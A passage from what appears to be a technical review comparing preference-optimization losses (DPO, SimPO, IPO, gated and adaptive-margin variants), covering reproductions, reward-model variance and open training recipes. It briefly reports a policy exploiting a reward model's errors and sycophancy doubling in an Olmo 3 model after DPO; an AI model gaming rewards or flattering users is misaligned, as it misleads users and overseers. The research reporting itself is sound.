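Here $p_l$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when $p_l$ is 0.2, 0.50 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.05. No gradient flows through the gate. A second version instead uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with a lower threshold.

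The gate also keeps the pair's gradient weight from fading. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 30 nats while the preferred answer's hasn't changed. The pair's weight is 0.05 under DPO but 0.44 with a gate of 0.08, and most of the gated update raises the preferred answer.

Gating can protect the preferred answer's likelihood while harming the ranking. In the example of gradient entanglement with a similarity of 0.8, gating multiplies the rejected answer's part of the update by $q$. The preferred answer's probability rises whenever $q$ is below 0.83, but if $q$ is below 0.19, the rejected answer's probability rises even faster and the margin shrinks.

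The next table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia 410M on Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO, mean probability | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Without a gate, IPO's finite target prevented most of the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood. The gated versions raised that likelihood slightly, with a margin about 40% smaller than DPO's. Preferred answers also became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. On LLaMA-7B, however, even ordinary DPO left the preferred answers' likelihood almost unchanged on the dialogue data and raised it on UltraFeedback.

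The evidence on answer quality is more limited. Two GPT judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of cases across 32 comparisons, all using the same 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi list evaluation on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as future work.

### Where accuracy does predict win rate

The results of Chen and colleagues support the use of ranking accuracy when the policy is close to the reference model. The policy then still writes much the same kind of text as the reference model, so ranking typical answers better tends to improve what it writes. HyPO's clipping, for example, improved both ranking accuracy and the judge's verdicts.

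Training on pairs of answers that the policy generated should narrow the gap further. These pairs contain the policy's own mistakes, so correcting their order lowers the probability of faults that users would otherwise see. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite several studies in which such data made offline training more effective. Iterative DPO, which uses the policy's own answers, beat every offline method in the DP3O experiment, though fresh labels may explain part of its advantage.

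The refusal experiment shows that training a model on its own answers doesn't by itself prevent displacement. Both models had written their own training pairs, but displacement still occurred because the two answers were too alike. Human-checked refusals and non-refusals from other models didn't cause displacement. In this experiment, the difference in meaning between the answers mattered more than which model wrote them.

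### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a reward model is useful in RLHF. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training a policy with an accurate reward model can be very slow if the model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the gradient also depends on their spread. For two equally likely answers, changing the rewards from 0.1 and −0.1 to 1 and −1 keeps the order the same but raises the variance from 0.01 to 1.

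The training time needed for a given improvement has a proven lower limit that scales as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies this limit by about 4.6.

To test this, they treated a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained other reward models on its preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows some of these models, with rewards on a common scale. "Own answers" means answers from the Pythia 2.8B policy that they then trained.

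| Reward model | Variance on own answers | Accuracy on own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The deliberately compressed reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, though the negative correlation partly reflects the compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

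Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause this problem. DPO has no separate reward model, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. But the finding about UltraFeedback answers is another reason to measure accuracy on answers that the policy might write.

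### When ranking accuracy is the limit

Ranking accuracy matters most when a system chooses between given answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, whatever the spread of its rewards. If the candidates include a good answer, only a ranking error can prevent the system from choosing it.

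For a policy that writes its own answers, misranking is likely to be the main obstacle when the preference pairs resemble what the policy writes, the two answers in each pair differ in the quality that matters, and the policy is still close to its reference model. The preferred answers, or others as good, must also stay likely under the policy. In such cases, a target margin that leads the policy to rank more pairs correctly has a good chance of improving its answers.

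Answer quality is more likely to be limited by where training moves probability than by ranking accuracy once the policy has moved far from the reference model, or when the paired answers are nearly alike or the task has few correct answers. In these cases, a larger target margin makes training keep widening a difference that is already large enough, and ranking accuracy can go on rising as the answers get worse. A fall in the preferred answers' log-probability is a useful warning but not proof of harm, because displacement can be benign. Developers can only tell whether it is harmful by sampling new answers during training and judging them.

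## How margin methods compare under the same conditions

Teams that propose a margin method usually tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and may copy scores for those other methods from earlier papers instead of training models with them again. Comparisons are more reliable when one team trains every method on the same model and data. Few such comparisons exist, and even fewer include adaptive margins.

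### A reproduction on HelpSteer3

In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 with their own methods, DPO and eight other published or simple alternatives. Each final policy received 150 updates and then answered the same 800 prompts. A Skywork reward model compared each policy's answers with the DPO policy's. The last column of the table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

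| Method | Source of the margin | Win rate against DPO | 95% interval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | reference model only | – | – | 16.4% |
| Fixed-margin DPO | rated strength | 54.8% | 51.4–58.2% | 15.7% |
| ODPO | rated strength × 0.75 | 52.8% | 49.4–56.2% | 17.3% |
| MMPO | rated strength, as a soft target | 45.8% | 42.4–49.2% | 13.7% |
| γ-PO | policy's score gaps | 49.8% | 46.4–53.2% | 14.8% |
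| β-DPO | policy's score gaps, through $\beta$ | 8.7% | 6.8–10.7% | 0.5% |
| SimPO | constant | 58.9% | 55.6–62.4% | 15.3% |
| ULNM-DPO-WR without the learned scale | rated strength | 56.6% | 53.1–60.0% | 17.8% |
| ULNM-DPO-WR | rated strength and learned prompt scale | 65.3% | 62.0–68.6% | 21.6% |

ULNM-DPO-WR, the paper's final method, came first under both judges. SimPO came second on the HelpSteer3 prompts but scored below DPO on AlpacaEval, so the order of SimPO and DPO depends on the test. With a 1B model, SimPO won only 51.2% of comparisons against DPO, while ULNM-DPO-WR won 61.5%.

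Several rows are less informative than they look. "Fixed-margin DPO" gives each pair a margin equal to its rated strength of 1, 2 or 3, so it is ODPO with a different multiplier, and the 1.9-point difference between them is weak evidence about either. MMPO is meant to restrain training on close pairs, but the chosen setting treats even a slight preference as nearly certain, with target probabilities of 90%, 98.8% and 99.9% for the three strengths.

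The γ-PO row hardly tests γ-PO, because the run was almost identical to DPO. Khorasani and colleagues chose an average target of 0.02, the smallest of the four values they tried, and strongly penalised unequal targets. Their loss subtracts only each target's deviation from the average, which can't exceed about 0.00004 under the published formula.

This accident gives a rough idea of how much results vary when the loss stays the same. At 8B, the γ-PO policy won 49.8% of comparisons with DPO, close to the expected 50%, but its AlpacaEval score was 1.6 points lower. At 1B it won 54.6%, with an interval of 51.3% to 57.9%. The intervals account only for the choice of prompts, so even a result whose interval excludes 50% could be due to chance differences between training runs.

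β-DPO's collapse probably also comes from the implementation. Its original rule adjusts $\beta$ according to the score gap, which already contains the factor $\beta_0$. The formula in the reproduction leaves that factor out, so with $\beta_0=0.05$ it reacts 20 times as strongly. A batch average 5 nats below the running average is enough to push $\beta$ down to its floor of 0.001. The resulting model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 8,445 characters, about four times the length of DPO's. On HelpSteer2, with a 1B model, β-DPO won 57.6% of comparisons against DPO.

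The advantage of ULNM-DPO-WR is much larger than any of these discrepancies, but it comes from a single training seed. Khorasani and colleagues repeated three earlier versions of their method at 1B with a second seed, and each win rate changed by less than a point, which is reassuring. They searched for the baselines' settings at 1B but report no search at 8B. ULNM-DPO-WR also benefited from its five pilot models, while no baseline was given similar extra compute for longer training or a wider search.

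All the win rates also depend on one set of DPO answers. On a separate panel of 400 prompts, ten of the eleven alternatives to DPO had higher win rates than on the 800 prompts, with SimPO at 61.0% and ULNM-DPO-WR at 68.0%. If the DPO policy answers a set of prompts badly, every other method looks better on it. Comparing each method with the model before preference training avoids this problem. On the 800 prompts, DPO beat that model 59.4% of the time, SimPO 62.9% and ULNM-DPO-WR 70.1%.

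### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the trained models were tested on 1,319 new problems. DPO averaged 49.8% accuracy. ORPO, which compares the odds of the two answers and uses no reference model, scored highest at 53.9%, and SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%.

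No variant was significantly better than DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here 19. Only SimPO was significantly worse. However, the test could easily have missed useful gains, because DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If another method varied as much, its average over five runs would have to differ from DPO's by about 6 points to be significant. Li says the design can detect effects of 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with ORPO's 4.1-point lead not being significant.

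SimPO's result depends heavily on its settings. The text says that each variant used its published defaults, but the appendix lists $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO. With those settings, the score gap reaches the target only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 5 nats higher than the rejected answer's, which would make its typical token about 148 times as probable. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tuned SimPO over a range taken from earlier work, with $\beta$ from 2.0 to 2.5 and $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 1.6. Those values put the target between 0.12 and 0.8 nats per token.

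With the settings in the appendix, a pair has a gradient weight of 0.63 when the preferred answer trails by 0.5 nats per token and 0.61 when it leads by 0.5. The loss treats misranked and correctly ranked pairs almost alike and keeps updating the model on both. The 11.5-point deficit is therefore evidence against these settings, but little evidence about how SimPO performs with its recommended ones.

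At 7B, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%. Li describes this as a reversal of the ranking with scale, but the 85.8% counts only answers in the required format. Under a more flexible rule, DPO led with 85.0% to SimPO's 81.0%. The 7B runs also trained only small adapters, whereas the 1.5B runs updated the whole model. Even without these complications, a 2-point lead on 1,319 problems would be weak evidence.

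A software fault further limits the statistics. Li found that the data loader ignored the random seed, so runs with different seeds saw the examples in the same order. At 7B, the two SimPO runs had identical scores, as did the two DPO runs. In the study of variants, 12 of the 20 loss functions reached exactly the same final training loss in all five runs, although the reported accuracies vary, so it is unclear how independent those runs were. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%, so the gap was real for these settings.

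The study includes few of the adaptive margins, and it omits AMaPO, γ-PO and MMPO. Its "ODPO" is online DPO, which has no offset, and its "AlphaPO" is a different method from AlphaDPO. It does include β-DPO and FocalPO, which adjust each pair's influence using the policy's scores. They averaged 45.8% and 47.0%, below DPO, but the differences are well within the noise. Li describes β-DPO's training as extremely unstable.

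The large differences on GSM8K didn't appear on other tests. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, five of the 1.5B models scored within 0.54 points of one another, and SimPO came second. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, the trained models' averages differed by 0.47 points. A ranking of losses based on one narrow benchmark may therefore mostly reflect how well each model learned that benchmark's answer format.

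### Eight losses with separate tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses, tuning each one instead of relying on defaults. They usually tried at least six values of $\beta$ and several learning rates per loss, and the whole comparison took about 651 GPU-days. None of the eight has an adaptive margin, but the comparison is useful for assessing the constant target in SimPO and the finite target in IPO.

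The main distinction is between pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between two answers' scores, and pointwise losses, which raise one score and lower the other separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. Llama 3.1 8B models trained on UltraFeedback with these four methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, while those trained with the four pointwise methods scored 13.5% to 17.3%.

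Among the pairwise methods, SimPO scored highest on this test at 21.5%, against 19.0% for DPO and 19.1% for IPO. Each figure has a 95% interval of nearly 2 points either way. On Mistral 7B, SimPO led on Arena-Hard and IPO led on length-controlled AlpacaEval. On a summarisation task, DPO, IPO and SimPO each won between 91% and 92% of comparisons, so the task was too easy to separate them.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. That is fair for the pairwise methods as a group, although a method other than DPO often scored highest on a given test. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found that IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing Amazon reviews.

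DPO had a clearer advantage over SimPO in mathematics. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 models trained on pairs of worked solutions, with averages taken over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Test | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GSM8K | 83.0% | 78.9% |
| 7B | average | 30.2% | 28.9% |
| 14B | GSM8K | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| 14B | average | 32.8% | 31.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues' result is better evidence than SimPO's first place at 7B in Li's study, because they tuned both methods for the task and checked answers against known solutions, which avoids errors by a judge. Their result also fits the earlier finding that raising SimPO's target margin can lower the likelihood of preferred answers, which should do the most harm when few answers are correct.

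The best settings for SimPO were far from the usual ones. On mathematics the best $\beta$ was 20, compared with 1 or 2 on UltraFeedback. The best target at 14B was 0.05 nats per token, one sixteenth of the best at 7B. With these 14B settings, a pair's gradient weight falls to 0.1 once the preferred answer leads by 0.16 nats per token. With the settings in Li's appendix, which a table of results would also label "SimPO", the same fall requires a lead of 27 nats per token.

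### Learning rates and measurement error

The learning rate is as important as $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the best value differs between methods. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) selected rates of $10^{-7}$ for SimPO, $3\times10^{-7}$ for DPO and $10^{-6}$ for a normalised version of DPO, all on the same 7B model. *GAW-PO* (2026) doubled the rate from SimPO's official implementation because SimPO did not learn at the original rate. The best value also depends on the base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, an open model family, needed much higher rates than those in a recipe designed for Llama 3.1.

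Giving every method the same learning rate may favour whichever method that rate suits. It can also make a margin look more useful than it is. A larger margin keeps gradient weights high for longer, so the policy tends to move further from its starting point, as it does with a higher learning rate. If DPO's learning rate was too low, adding a margin could improve the model's answers just by moving the policy further. To rule this out, an experiment would have to tune the learning rate separately with and without the margin.

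Even with perfect tuning, many reported gains are too small for the usual tests to detect. Papers on adaptive margins often report gains of 1 to 3 points over SimPO, but with 800 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about 3.5 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 1 point would take about 9,600 prompts. In the 8B experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the standard error on AlpacaEval was about 0.8 points for the length-controlled win rate and 1.2 to 1.3 for the raw one. These standard errors don't include differences between training runs.

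Most of this evidence also comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the 14B mathematics runs are the largest in these comparisons. SimPO's standing relative to DPO changed between the 1B and 8B models on HelpSteer3. Nobody has shown in a controlled test that an adaptive margin's advantage at 8B holds in a much larger model.

### What open recipes use

Developers who publish complete training recipes have a different incentive from authors who propose a new loss, because they only need something that works. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO for *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for fine-tuning Llama models. Only the length-normalised version improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so the developers tuned it further and adopted it. With $\hat r_\theta$ again standing for DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$,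 its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

This loss divides each response's log-probability by its length, as SimPO does, but it adds no target margin and keeps the reference model, which sets a separate per-token target for each pair. Khorasani and colleagues' final method combines this loss with the rated strength and the learned scale.

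Ai2 used the same loss with $\beta=5$ for its next generation of open models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). When both answers are 365 tokens long, this is equivalent to ordinary DPO with $\beta\approx0.014$. Papers on preference data also use the loss, including *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026).

These choices contradict the advice of Raheja and Pochhi, who recommend SimPO as the default for most users and say that it consistently outperforms DPO. Neither the Tulu developers nor, on mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues found this. But the recipes are not evidence that adaptive margins fail, since *Tulu 3* lists none among the methods its developers tried.

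### Data and sampling

The Olmo 3 developers put much of their effort into choosing the pairs. At first, they replaced the models that wrote the answers for the older OLMo 2 data with better ones, but this brought no improvement. They then made sure that the two answers in each pair differed clearly in quality, and the resulting pairs worked significantly better than the OLMo 2 data. Methods such as ODPO address the same problem by giving nearly equal pairs less influence, whereas the Olmo 3 developers avoided creating such pairs.

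*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the final mixture of preference pairs. In 125,000 pairs, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 generated the preferred answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter version generated the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 covered multi-turn conversations. The *Olmo 3* paper reports that the two large groups improved different skills, so combining them worked best.

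The choice of data can also cause harm that a win rate may miss. After the DPO stage, the 7B model's rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled. Training only on the judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on pairs from the strong and weak models.

Before filtering, preferred answers in the Olmo 3 data tended to be longer than rejected ones, and in a fifth of the pairs the difference was more than about 540 tokens. Controlling for length lowered the model's benchmark scores after DPO, but the model then trained more reliably in the reinforcement learning stage and ended up better. Picking the loss with the highest score straight after preference training could therefore be a mistake if more training follows.

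Some studies measure the effects of both data and algorithm. Raheja and Pochhi cite 2024 experiments by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the model's new answers, improved them by 2.5%. Li found a larger difference between offline and on-policy training. With a 1.5B-parameter model, a reinforcement learning method that sampled new answers throughout training reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO, but used about eight times as much GPU time.

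On-policy sampling may not explain all of that difference. The reinforcement learning runs could also reward correct answers directly, because each problem has a known solution, while DPO trained only on a fixed set of pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K's own solutions, with no sampling, reached 54.4%. DPO scored 5 points lower on this task, so a better margin would first have to close that gap.
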